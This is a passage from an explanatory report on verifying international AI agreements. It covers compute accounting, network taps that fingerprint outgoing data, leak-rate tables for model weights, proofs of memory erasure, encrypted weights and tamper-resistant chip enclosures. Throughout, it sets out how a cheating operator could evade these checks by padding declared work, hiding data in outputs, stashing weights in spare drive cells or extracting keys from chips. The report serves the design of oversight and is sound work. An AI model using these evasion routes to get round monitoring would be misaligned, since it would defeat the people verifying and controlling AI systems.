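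The repetition would take place on a small cluster that both sides had inspected and guarded. The operator's models and data could enter, but only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" could leave.

A dishonest operator would try to make its declared work look larger than it was. It might declare the same job twice, or submit a program padded with pointless calculations that it never ran. Each invented chip-hour could hide one spent on undeclared work, just as a plutonium plant can hide a diversion by overstating its waste. Inspectors could search for duplicates and examine the code for padding, though Baker and colleagues consider padding harder to counter. An operator might also write "training" code that just loads weights it had prepared earlier. Requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data would make that more difficult, but researchers have done only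 limited testing of such defences.

### Reproducing a model's answers exactly

Repeating a computation on AI chips often gives a slightly different result, because the chips round their numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it first adds the two 4s, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Inspectors who have to tolerate such differences may overlook small deliberate changes, including messages hidden in the answers or extra work done alongside the declared work.

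*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether these differences are random. Cankaya ran several families of open-weight models on rented NVIDIA chips, using two standard, unmodified programs. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when Cankaya kept the same chip type, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together. Runs on different chips of the same type also matched.

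The exceptions were some models with weights rounded to whole numbers. Their software let parallel parts of the chip add results in whatever order they finished, which changed from run to run. In one case, switching routines for the same model removed the problem.

Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In a test on one major component of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. For another component, its results exactly matched those from four types of NVIDIA chip. Inspectors may therefore be able to check an operator's work without owning the same chips or trusting them.

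The operator would have to record the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed at each step. It could store a hash of one late intermediate result instead of all the intermediate numbers. If it misreports a share p of its records and inspectors repeat k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is:

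1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, and Cankaya's figures suggest that a few dozen server processors could do this many every day. Sampling is much less likely to catch rarer falsehoods: if 100 records in a billion were false, the same checks would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding one.

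The study covers inference on NVIDIA chips, not training, which more often uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Processing an undeclared request alongside a declared one usually changes the rounding of the declared answer, which would expose the extra work. But while a model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests did not affect the rounding, so undeclared work at that stage could be missing from the balance. Some newer software deliberately removes the effect altogether. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software that preserves it.

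Re-running also tests only the work the operator declared. One remedy is a *network tap*, a device that records or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so the operator would later have to show which declared work produced it.

### Chips missing from the register

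The capacity term can be no more accurate than the list of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accounting because the registry would track each chip from the factory through installation to destruction. Ansari thinks such a registry needs engineering work but no new science. Tracking would be easier because fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips as of 2023. National authorities could also check declared clusters against the sales records that Scher and colleagues propose collecting.

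A registry that starts today has the same weakness as an initial declaration of plutonium, because many chips already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips can supply 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, more than 300 times the unexplained hours in the example above. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a state that had secretly collected even 3,000 of them could do as much computing as the 3 per cent error would hide. Better meters in declared data centres would not detect this computing, because the hidden chips would not be included in the balance.

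### Stored copies and small deployments

Compute accounting can limit large-scale training and large-scale use. It cannot find stored copies of a model, because storing and copying a file use no chip-hours and so do not change the balance.

Inspectors also cannot use the balance to find a small deployment. Sixteen chips running a forbidden model all year use 140,000 chip-hours, or 0.016 per cent of what 100,000 chips can supply. A 3 per cent margin could hide 3,000 chips running day and night. At the rates estimated earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, those chips could do the work of 1,500 to 10,500 people. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside the chips, or network taps, might eventually allow closer control of small deployments, but both need much more development.

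### How better algorithms erode the balance

As algorithms improve, the same number of unexplained chip-hours can train more models of a given capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model as capable as V3 would take about 310,000 chip-hours to train two years after the original, and the 26 million unexplained chip-hours would be enough for more than 80 such models instead of nine. To keep the figure at nine, inspectors would have to reduce their error from 3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent in those two years. Faster chips make the problem worse, because they perform more operations per hour.

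*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a way to reduce the number of chip-hours that need close accounting. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still run a model that answers written questions, but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But developers are getting better at training over slow connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

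Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden chips to fail before monitoring of known chips does, because a violation that needs fewer chips can take place in a smaller building. Governments could keep verification working for longer by limiting the production of new chips and perhaps the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. Baker and colleagues describe this as a costly way to gain time.

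## Accounting for data that leaves a data centre

Compute accounting does not reveal that a model has been copied, but the copy has to leave the data centre before anyone can use it elsewhere. Some researchers therefore propose keeping the weights inside known data centres and accounting for all data that leaves them.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider how to account for every running copy of a model when monitoring inference. The most promising solution they find is to confine the weights to the data centre that trained them, or to a few others, and monitor those places closely. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years to develop. AI companies already want to protect weights from thieves, but a treaty would also need protection against the data centre's operators and their government. They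 suggest that countries could work on this security together.

They also mention a more speculative version, in which only a small but essential part of the model stays in a monitored building. Using the model elsewhere would then depend on that building, unless someone reproduced the missing part.

### How long a model would take to leak out

The time it takes to copy a model out of a data centre unnoticed depends on the rate of unexplained output, meaning outgoing data that inspectors cannot match to declared work. The table gives this time for a one-terabyte model and a 50-gigabyte model.

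| Unexplained output | Total in 30 days | One-terabyte model | 50-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 2.6 terabytes | 12 days | 14 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 260 gigabytes | 116 days | 6 days |
| 1 kilobyte a second | 2.6 gigabytes | 32 years | 19 months |
| 100 bits a second | 32 megabytes | 2,500 years | 127 years |

Upload limits are less effective for smaller models. The forum post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed the approach, but its author later found it less compelling for this reason, and guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion weights. At four bits each, those weights would take up 50 gigabytes.

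At one megabyte a second, all of a one-terabyte model could leave between monthly inspections, and 60 per cent of it between weekly ones. At one kilobyte a second, only 3 per cent would leave in a year. Inspectors would have to keep a running total across visits, as they do with material unaccounted for (MUF) at a plutonium plant, because data that has left stays out. A state that let out 84 gigabytes a month would have a complete copy of the model after a year.

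They would also have to add up the leaks from every data centre that holds the same model. If ten data centres each leaked a different tenth of a one-terabyte model at one kilobyte a second, the whole model would be out in about three years, instead of the 32 years it would take from one data centre.

Negotiators could set a limit on unexplained output by working backwards from the total they were willing to let leave. For example, if they wanted no more than a tenth of a 50-gigabyte model to leave in three years, they would have to limit unexplained output to about 53 bytes a second across all the buildings.

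### Fingerprinting the traffic

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four colleagues propose accounting for this data with a network tap on every data cable between the data centre and the outside world. A customer's question comes in through a tap, and the chips' answer goes out through a tap in small packets. Without interpreting the data, the tap hashes a fixed number of packets together and immediately sends the hash to the verifier. The hash commits the operator to the data without revealing it.

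One hash may cover parts of several answers. In an example from the paper, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and two questions produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 go into the next hash. The operator stores the original data and keeps a list of which answers each hash covers.

The two sides would have to agree on how much data each hash covers. Checking a hash that covered a month of data would mean repeating a month's work. But if each hash covered only one token, the verifier could identify the token by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and seeing which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing 100 packets together would prevent this kind of guessing.

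Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The verifier supplies the device that calculates the hashes, and a glass splitter on its outgoing cable gives the operator a copy of everything it sends. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the device sends only those. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

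Later, the verifier challenges the operator to produce the data behind a random sample of the hashes. Cankaya's preferred version puts the checking facility inside the operator's own data centre, so that no confidential data have to leave, even in encrypted form. The facility contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster compares the data with the hash, re-runs the declared work and produces a verdict. If the verdicts match, the facility releases a short result in an agreed format.

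An operator that had sent out a file of weights could not later produce an ordinary answer with the same hash. An operator that produces no matching data fails the challenge. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or the equipment may be faulty, so inspectors investigate. They also investigate if the clusters disagree, in which case no verdict leaves the facility.

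The operator would have to store a great deal of data, but could afford to. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate up to 1.26 million terabytes a year. They estimate that the drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost, and expect more efficient formatting to reduce that figure greatly.

### How many checks inspectors would need

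In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity would send out about 75 gigabytes a second. Most of this is the roughly 250 bytes of formatting and labels sent with each token. Every 13 seconds, the data centre would send out as much data as a one-terabyte model contains. To keep unexplained output below one megabyte a second, inspectors would have to account for all but one byte in 75,000. By comparison, the IAEA's reference value for measurement error at a reprocessing plant is one part in 100.

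Data are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because a hash either matches or it does not. Random checks can therefore be effective even against a small leak. A day's output would be about 6,500 terabytes, so a one-terabyte model would make up 1/6,500 of it. If the operator passed the weights off as ordinary answers, about 19,000 random checks a day would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one false record before the whole model had left.

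The same number of daily checks works for a slow leak, because the false records are rarer but inspectors have more days to find one. For a 50-gigabyte model they would need about 390,000 checks a day, fewer than the millions of pieces of work that Cankaya expects an automated system to screen daily. These calculations assume that each false record contains only weights and that a check always recognises it.

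So many checks would also produce false alarms. If technical faults spoiled one check in 10,000, inspectors doing 19,000 a day would have to investigate about two unexplained mismatches daily. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, and that an operator could disguise cheating as faults if everyone dismissed the mismatches. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch and how much more the operator must disclose at each stage.

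Permitted outputs could also carry hidden data. Cankaya's note on taps estimates a rate of about 100 bits a second, while the later paper gives a worst case of 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Nobody has yet tested the lower estimate against real data-centre traffic. The worst-case rate would be much lower if inspectors could reproduce declared work exactly.

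### What engineers have built so far

Most of the components needed to account for data leaving a data centre already exist. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, partly so that regulators can see what traders did. Cankaya estimates that the materials for taps at the edge of a data centre would cost about $885,000 even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is roughly 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost.

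The complete system is still only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They expect dedicated hardware to keep up because similar devices already do. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, which security specialists would then have to try to defeat.

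Some related work is further along. *Fides* is an open-source software version of a hashing tap. According to its documentation, the hardware firm Amodo graded 17 engineering tasks needed for taps and re-running, most of them as not started or not on track. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. It relied on special security features in the hardware, which Cankaya doubts rival governments would trust.

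Limiting how fast a cable can carry data is simpler than recording the data. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits hampered training but still allowed inference, and Amodo has built a prototype limiter. However, a limit that allows inference may also allow someone to copy the weights out. A group of 256 chips answering customers at full speed sends out about 96 megabytes a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave in about three hours, so inspectors would still need to know what data was being sent.

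### RAND's secure data centres

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes purpose-built sites that would run finished models and protect them from theft by the most capable foreign governments. Designers would divide each site into sections connected by *data diodes*, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A diode on an incoming line prevents anyone from using that line to send weights out. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the rules for exchanging data between sections work as intended.

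These sites would have few outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter. RAND accepts that this makes them unsuitable for most purposes, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says builders could use proven technology, and urges them to begin detailed designs and prototypes.

The main weakness for a treaty is that the owner controls the site. A diode can stop a foreign hacker, but a government could still order its own staff to install another cable. A site where a model answers questions also needs some way to send the answers out. Inspectors could use RAND's design to reduce the number of exits they had to watch, but would still need their own taps and guards.

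### Why outgoing data cannot be accounted for like plutonium

The accounts for outgoing data use a simple equation:

unexplained output = all recorded outgoing data − output of verified declared work

Unlike a plutonium balance, this equation covers only flows. It omits data that bypass the taps, and no later inventory will reveal that they left. The accounts also begin when the taps start working, so they don't cover copies made earlier.

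If a tap on a 100-gigabit link failed for two minutes, someone could copy a one-terabyte model out of the data centre, and no later measurement could show whether they had. Inspectors could require the connection to shut down whenever a tap failed, but this would be expensive. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips can earn about $100,000 a day. Backup taps would make shutdowns less frequent.

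Companies also have legitimate reasons to send weights out, for example to serve customers from a second data centre. That building would need taps and guards too. Inspectors could hash the file at both ends to confirm that the same file arrived, which is far more exact than comparing a sender's and a recipient's figures for plutonium. Training one model across several data centres is harder to monitor. A participant in the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* points out that the links between sites carry enormous amounts of data and would be difficult to secure.

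The taps are useful only if inspectors also control the rest of the building. Cankaya would have them continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the cables to the taps, who enters and leaves, and which devices those people handle. They would also use sensors to detect suspicious radio and sound signals. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than about a kilobit a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, it would take about 250 years to send out a one-terabyte model. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* concludes that component costs should not prevent such defences, but that inspectors would have to check them for tampering.

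Someone who carried a full one-terabyte drive past the guards would remove as much data as a leak of one kilobyte a second would in 32 years. Guards would therefore have to search people for drives and check equipment that leaves for ordinary reasons. Using failure rates that Meta reported, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Some repairs would mean removing parts that can store data. Before such a part left the building, inspectors would have to see it destroyed or obtain proof that its memory no longer held any weights.

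## Proving that a machine's memory has been wiped

Inspectors can test whether a drive is free of model weights by having the owner fill it with random data. They cannot rely on the drive's list of files, because the owner controls the software that produces the list. Since the drive's capacity is fixed, any file the owner keeps takes up space needed for the random data. This limit is the closest digital counterpart to the conservation of nuclear material.

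A *proof of secure erasure* lets a verifier check that a machine's memory has been wiped. In the simplest version, the verifier sends the prover exactly as many random bits as the memory can hold. The prover overwrites everything with them, then reads them back to the verifier, who compares them with the originals. If they match, the memory had no room for anything else.

### The chance of hiding a file

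Suppose a memory holds 10 bits, so the verifier's random number is one of 1,024 possible values. A prover who secretly keeps 3 bits of something else has 7 left, and 7 bits can represent only 128 values. The prover can therefore return the right number in at most 128 of the 1,024 cases, a one-in-eight chance. For a memory of n bits, of which the prover keeps s, the chance of passing is at most:

2ⁿ⁻ˢ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ˢ

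A prover that keeps s bits of old data in effect has to guess the s bits of new data that did not fit. Keeping 20 bits, less than three letters of text, leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A one-terabyte model has 8 trillion bits, so nobody could hide one by guessing.

Reading back the whole memory takes a long time, so the verifier can instead ask for randomly chosen blocks. A cheating prover then also passes if no question hits a missing block. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, prove that a cheating prover's chance of passing is at most (1 − 1/m)ʳ + 2⁻ˢ, where m is the number of blocks and r the number of questions. The first term is the chance that all r questions avoid a single missing block. If a share f of the blocks is missing, that chance falls to (1 − f)ʳ.

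The table shows how many questions the verifier must ask for a 99.9 per cent chance of asking about a missing block, if the prover discards just enough random data to make room for a model.

| Memory to wipe | Hidden model | Share of memory | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 terabytes | 1 terabyte | 6.7% | 100 |
| 500 terabytes | 1 terabyte | 0.2% | 3,450 |
| 500 terabytes | 50 gigabytes | 0.01% | 69,000 |

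At one millisecond each, 69,000 questions would take just over a minute. Filling the memory takes far longer.

### What the proof assumes

The verifier has to know how much memory the machine has. If a drive labelled as one terabyte actually holds two, the prover can store both the random data and a model. Perito and Tsudik, who invented the method, assume in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* that nobody has altered the hardware, and remark that no check by software alone can succeed if someone has. That assumption is more reasonable for a factory sensor with a virus than for a machine owned by a government that may want to cheat, so treaty inspectors would have to open machines and look for extra memory.

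The random data must also be impossible to compress. A terabyte of zeros shrinks to a few bytes, which would leave nearly the whole drive free, but truly random data has no pattern to exploit. A model can usually be compressed, so the verifier should plan for a hidden file smaller than the original.

Finally, the prover must have no outside help, because a second machine could store the random data and supply the answers while the first kept its files. Perito and Tsudik required the device to communicate only with the verifier during the test, and suggested jamming its radio to ensure this.

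### From cheap sensors to AI servers

Perito and Tsudik introduced the proof in 2010 as a way to clear malicious software from small devices before installing new programs. Earlier researchers had tried sending random values to a SIM card and reading them back, or filling sensors' empty memory before deployment. Perito and Tsudik tested their version on a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, and sending the random data took about 59 seconds.

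They also reduced the reply to a single short number. An ordinary hash would not work, because the device could calculate it while the data arrived and discard each piece after use. They instead used a hash that needs a key, and took the key from the last few bits of the random data. The device cannot start the calculation until those bits arrive, so it has to store all the data before them.

Sending enough data to fill the memory is impractical for large machines. In later methods, the verifier sends only a short random number, the *seed*, from which the machine generates the rest. A prover could then cheat by keeping the seed, discarding the data and recalculating any block on request. To prevent this, the methods make recalculation slow, and the verifier rejects late answers. The machine computes the value for each memory location by hashing the values of several others, so replacing a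 discarded value requires repeating a long chain of earlier steps.

Time limits can also replace complete isolation. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), by Rolando Trujillo-Rasua, proposed timing the replies so that a distant accomplice could not supply them. Bursuc and colleagues, including Trujillo-Rasua, later found that a prover could beat this protocol by identifying and discarding data it would no longer need to answer future questions. Their own protocols withstand an accomplice with unlimited memory, provided that the prover's communication with it is slow.

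Until recently, researchers had tried these methods only on very small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven of them on three microcontrollers, erasing at most 8 kilobytes. For the protocols designed to work even if a distant accomplice helps the device, the researchers used 71 timed questions, enough to guarantee with 99.9 per cent confidence that the device had erased 90 per cent of the memory. That is a reasonable standard for a sensor, but the remaining tenth of a 500-terabyte rack could hold 50 one-terabyte models.

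### Amodo's test on AI hardware

*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports that in 2026 the hardware firm Amodo tried the seed method of Bursuc and colleagues on larger machines. The engineers began with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They wrote a stripped-down operating system, because an ordinary one moves data around in memory and shuts down programs that use too much of it. Their program wiped more than 1,900 of the computer's roughly 2,000 megabytes of working memory, and all of an attached drive.

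They then measured speeds on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips. Values that are quick to recalculate are useless for the test, so the machine must compute many more values than it keeps. For about 140 gigabytes of memory, a single large calculation would have meant computing more than 2,000 times as many values as the memory could hold and taken about 61 hours.

The engineers cut this time by dividing the memory into small sections and filling many at once. Within each section of ordinary working memory, recalculating a discarded value takes at least 65,536 hashes, but the server's processor could do only about 40,900 in the one millisecond they allowed for a reply. A processor 1.6 times as fast could therefore cheat, so inspectors would need to know what hardware was available or set a shorter time limit.

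Amodo estimated that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's GB200, a system whose chips sit in trays stacked in a rack, would take about 43 minutes, excluding the tray's drives. It scaled this estimate up from its measurements and did not wipe a full rack. The figure comes from a corrected analysis, since an earlier version of the results left out part of the security requirement.

Drives are much slower. The engineers filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. Its speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes, and filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling 15 terabytes of storage would take roughly 24 hours.

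Some accounts give the 24 hours as the time for a whole rack, but that would require the rack's trays to work in parallel. According to samdorey, a rack has 500 terabytes of memory in total, and writing that much to one drive after another at the measured speed would take about a month. The machine could in principle fill 15 one-terabyte drives in under two hours if it generated data fast enough to write to them all at once. Amodo plans to test this.

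### The memory left unwiped

Accounts of the test also say that more than 100 terabytes of memory were left unwiped in each rack, enough to hold about a hundred one-terabyte models. This figure comes from scaling up Amodo's estimates for individual devices to a whole rack, and Amodo did not measure it either. At most about 13.8 terabytes of it can be in the AI chips, since that is the total memory on all 72 chips in such a rack, according to SNIA (2026), a data-storage industry association.

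Most of the storage that a wipe cannot reach is spare capacity inside the drives. Manufacturers include extra cells to replace worn ones, and the computer normally cannot access these extras. An operator could hide a model in them only by rewriting the drive's internal software, which is a lot of work for an ordinary thief but well within a government's ability. Cankaya lists this spare capacity among the open problems.

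In the text of the post, samdorey expects less than about one gigabyte to remain unwipeable. This much lower figure seems to count only the operating system and other software that must stay in memory during the wipe. A gigabyte is a thousandth of a one-terabyte model, but if 1,000 machines in a data centre each kept one gigabyte, together they could store the whole model.

One proposed remedy is to keep drives out of the racks. Each rack would then have only the faster memory that Amodo expects to wipe in tens of minutes, and would reload approved models from separate storage after a wipe. The storage would still need guarding, and inspectors would have to check what came out of it, but they could concentrate on a few storage rooms instead of thousands of trays. Amodo has yet to study how such a data centre would work. It also has to find a way to wipe network switches, which have their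 own memory.

### Wiping connected machines

If inspectors wiped the machines in a data centre one tray at a time, the operator could preserve a model by moving it to a neighbouring tray and back. Amodo therefore wants to wipe everything in a system at the same time.

Timing a machine's replies is a weak defence against a helper machine in the same building. Cankaya reports that a server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds and can fetch data from another server in one or two microseconds. A neighbouring machine could therefore answer hundreds of times within the one millisecond that Amodo assumed. Inspectors would need much tighter time limits, and as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Unplugging the cables between machines is simpler, but it interrupts their work for longer.

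### What a wipe could do in a treaty

A network tap cannot show what was on the machines before it was installed, so the accounts for outgoing data have no opening inventory. A wipe would provide one, because the machines would then hold only random data and a small known program. Taps like those in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would record everything loaded after the wipe, so inspectors could work out what the machines should contain.

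Repeated wipes could also obstruct secret training, which depends on saving progress from one step to the next. Suppose inspectors wiped a rack every day, reloaded an approved model and limited other incoming data to 10 megabytes a second. An operator who had stored a partly trained one-terabyte model elsewhere would need about 28 hours to copy it back, so the next wipe would begin before the copy finished.

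A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3 per cent of a machine's time. If including the drives stretched each wipe to 24 hours, even a weekly wipe would take up 14 per cent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that new checkpoints would disappear before developers could finish uploading them to the machines that run models. Amodo's method is roughly ten times too slow for that, even without wiping the drives.

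Governments might also agree to delete a particular model. Inspectors could hash the file to confirm that it was the right one, then have the machine's memory overwritten with random data and check that the data was there. This would show that the model had been on the machine and that the machine no longer had room for it. Bursuc et al. and Gil-Pons et al. both warn that these proofs are not designed to defeat laboratory techniques for recovering overwritten data, so destroying a drive is safer if it is leaving the building for repair or disposal.

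### Copies on other machines

None of this shows that the wiped copy was the only one. The owner could have copied the model to a portable drive before the inspectors arrived. The wipe would still succeed and the proof would still be valid, but the owner could reload the model as soon as the inspectors left. Bursuc and colleagues explicitly allow for this in their mathematics, where the accomplice may have unlimited memory and so could hold everything that the wiped machine ever contained.

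An inspector cannot use the fixed size of one machine's memory to determine how many other machines exist. Ordinary memory cannot support a proof of deletion that also rules out copies, though quantum storage might one day do so.

Inspectors could rely much more on a deletion if they had monitored the model since before its training began. Suppose taps and guards had kept unexplained output so low that only a few per cent of the model could have left the building. If inspectors then wiped every machine and backup drive there at the same time, they would have good reason to believe that no complete copy survived. They would not have the same assurance about a model that existed before the taps were installed.

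## Encrypted weights and quantum copy protection

Because a memory wipe cannot rule out copies elsewhere, some researchers have looked for ways to make copies useless or impossible. Encryption can make a copied file useless to anyone without the key. Quantum physics forbids copying some kinds of information, and theorists have tried to extend that protection to programs.

### Encrypting weights for approved chips

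Encryption scrambles a file using a key, often a random number of 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly unscramble the file without the key. A developer could store a model only in encrypted form and release the key only to approved chips. A copy of the file would then be useless on a machine without an approved chip.

The chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. *Confidential computing* lets them do this out of the operator's sight, as *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts the data it sends from there to the memory chips. It keeps the key in circuits that no software can read, so the operator sees only scrambled data.

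Before releasing the model's key, the developer needs evidence that the processor is genuine and is running the right program. This evidence comes from a process called *attestation*. The processor hashes each program as it loads, then signs the results using a secret number that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the hashes against an approved list, and releases the key only if both checks pass.

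Google, Microsoft and Tencent already offer confidential computing to cloud customers, and Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services around it so that their own staff cannot read users' conversations. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a confidential computing mode.

These systems mainly protect against hackers and dishonest staff. Under a treaty, a government might have the chips in its own buildings for years. Gloria Z thinks the government could then extract keys relatively easily by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Attestation also covers only one protected area at a time, so an operator could run an undeclared model in a second area on the same machine.

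### Counting chips instead of copies

The developer can encrypt the model's key separately for each approved chip. If it does this for 5,000 chips, the model can run only on those chips, however many copies of the file exist. Moving 100 of them to a secret site would leave 100 fewer at the declared one. Inspectors could therefore count approved chips instead of finding every copy of the file.

This works only while the key stays inside the chips, because the key can be copied like any other data. It is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper. Even at 100 bits a second, it would leak out of a data centre in less than three seconds. Limits on outgoing data therefore do little to protect the key, and the scheme depends on the security of the chips.

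### Sealing the chips

In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, published three commissioned reports on *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG), a proposed way to secure AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the two main parts. A *guarantee processor* checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules and accepts new rules only if specified parties approve them. A *secure enclosure* protects both chips from tampering.

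In one version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. Someone tapping the cables between chips would learn nothing about the weights. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take computation equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity.

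The simplest enclosure, like an IAEA seal, would only show that someone had opened it. A more ambitious one would have a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh would change its electrical resistance, and the device would then erase its keys or destroy the chip with a surge of stored electricity. Another option is to derive the key from the electrical properties of the wall, so that breaking the wall destroys the key.

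The enclosure must also release up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. Petrie and Aarne found only four security devices for sale with the highest rating under the American standard for such enclosures. They think governments can probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

FlexHEG is still a proposal, although engineers have built a prototype that measures a chip's power use. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimated that chips with the technology built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of design to displace older ones in leading AI work. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed this kind of on-chip monitoring among the mechanisms that need research and development.

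### What one extracted key would do

Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that reveals tampering without preventing it is enough for checking what chips have done, because a state could not tamper with many chips unnoticed. This reasoning works for compute accounting, where a serious violation needs many chips, but not for protecting weights, because a state would need to open only one chip. With the model's key from that chip, it could decrypt the weights and run the model on any suitable hardware. Changing the key afterwards would not make the decrypted copy unusable.

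If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each failure destroys the chip, a state would ruin about 1,000 chips on average before it got the key. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that would cost about $31 million, which many governments could afford. The ruined chips would be missing from the inspectors' count, but the state could report them as ordinary breakdowns. A cluster of 200,000 chips has about 1,000 hardware failures every ten days, so inspectors would have to examine broken chips closely.

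Designers could make the theft harder by giving each chip the key to only part of the model. If the model were split into eight parts, the thief would have to break into eight chips, one for each part.

A state might also obtain the model's key without opening a chip. Anyone with access to the manufacturer's signing keys can produce a valid attestation for a chip that does not exist, and the developer would then send the model's key to an impostor. Gloria Z identifies AMD, Intel and NVIDIA as the companies whose signing keys these systems rely on. All three are American, so China would have good reason to object. Involving several parties in issuing the signing keys would reduce the problem, but they would still have to trust one another not to collude.

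### Building the weights into the hardware

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more radical approach by the company Taalas, which makes chips with a model's weights permanently built into the silicon. Each chip can run only that model, but it generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an ordinary AI chip. Gloria Z doubts that such chips would suit most of the industry, because developers change their models often. Designers also need the weights as an ordinary file before they can build them into the chip.

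*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes *secure weight modules*, devices that would hold the weights and perform only a fixed set of operations. They would have no operating system for an attacker to take over. The paper suggests they could also support international verification.

None of this helps with chips already in use. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) identifies a need for a way to tie a model to one device and prevent copying without changing the hardware. Developers can train a model to work only with a secret key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) develops this approach for cases where the weights have already left the protected hardware. But someone who steals the key along with the weights can still use the model.

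### The no-cloning theorem

Quantum systems can store information in a form that nobody can copy reliably. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or *qubit*, can also be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. For example, a photon's polarisation can be vertical, horizontal or a combination such as diagonal. Physicists write the two basic states as |0⟩ and |1⟩, and a superposition as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the numbers a and b give the contribution of each basic state.

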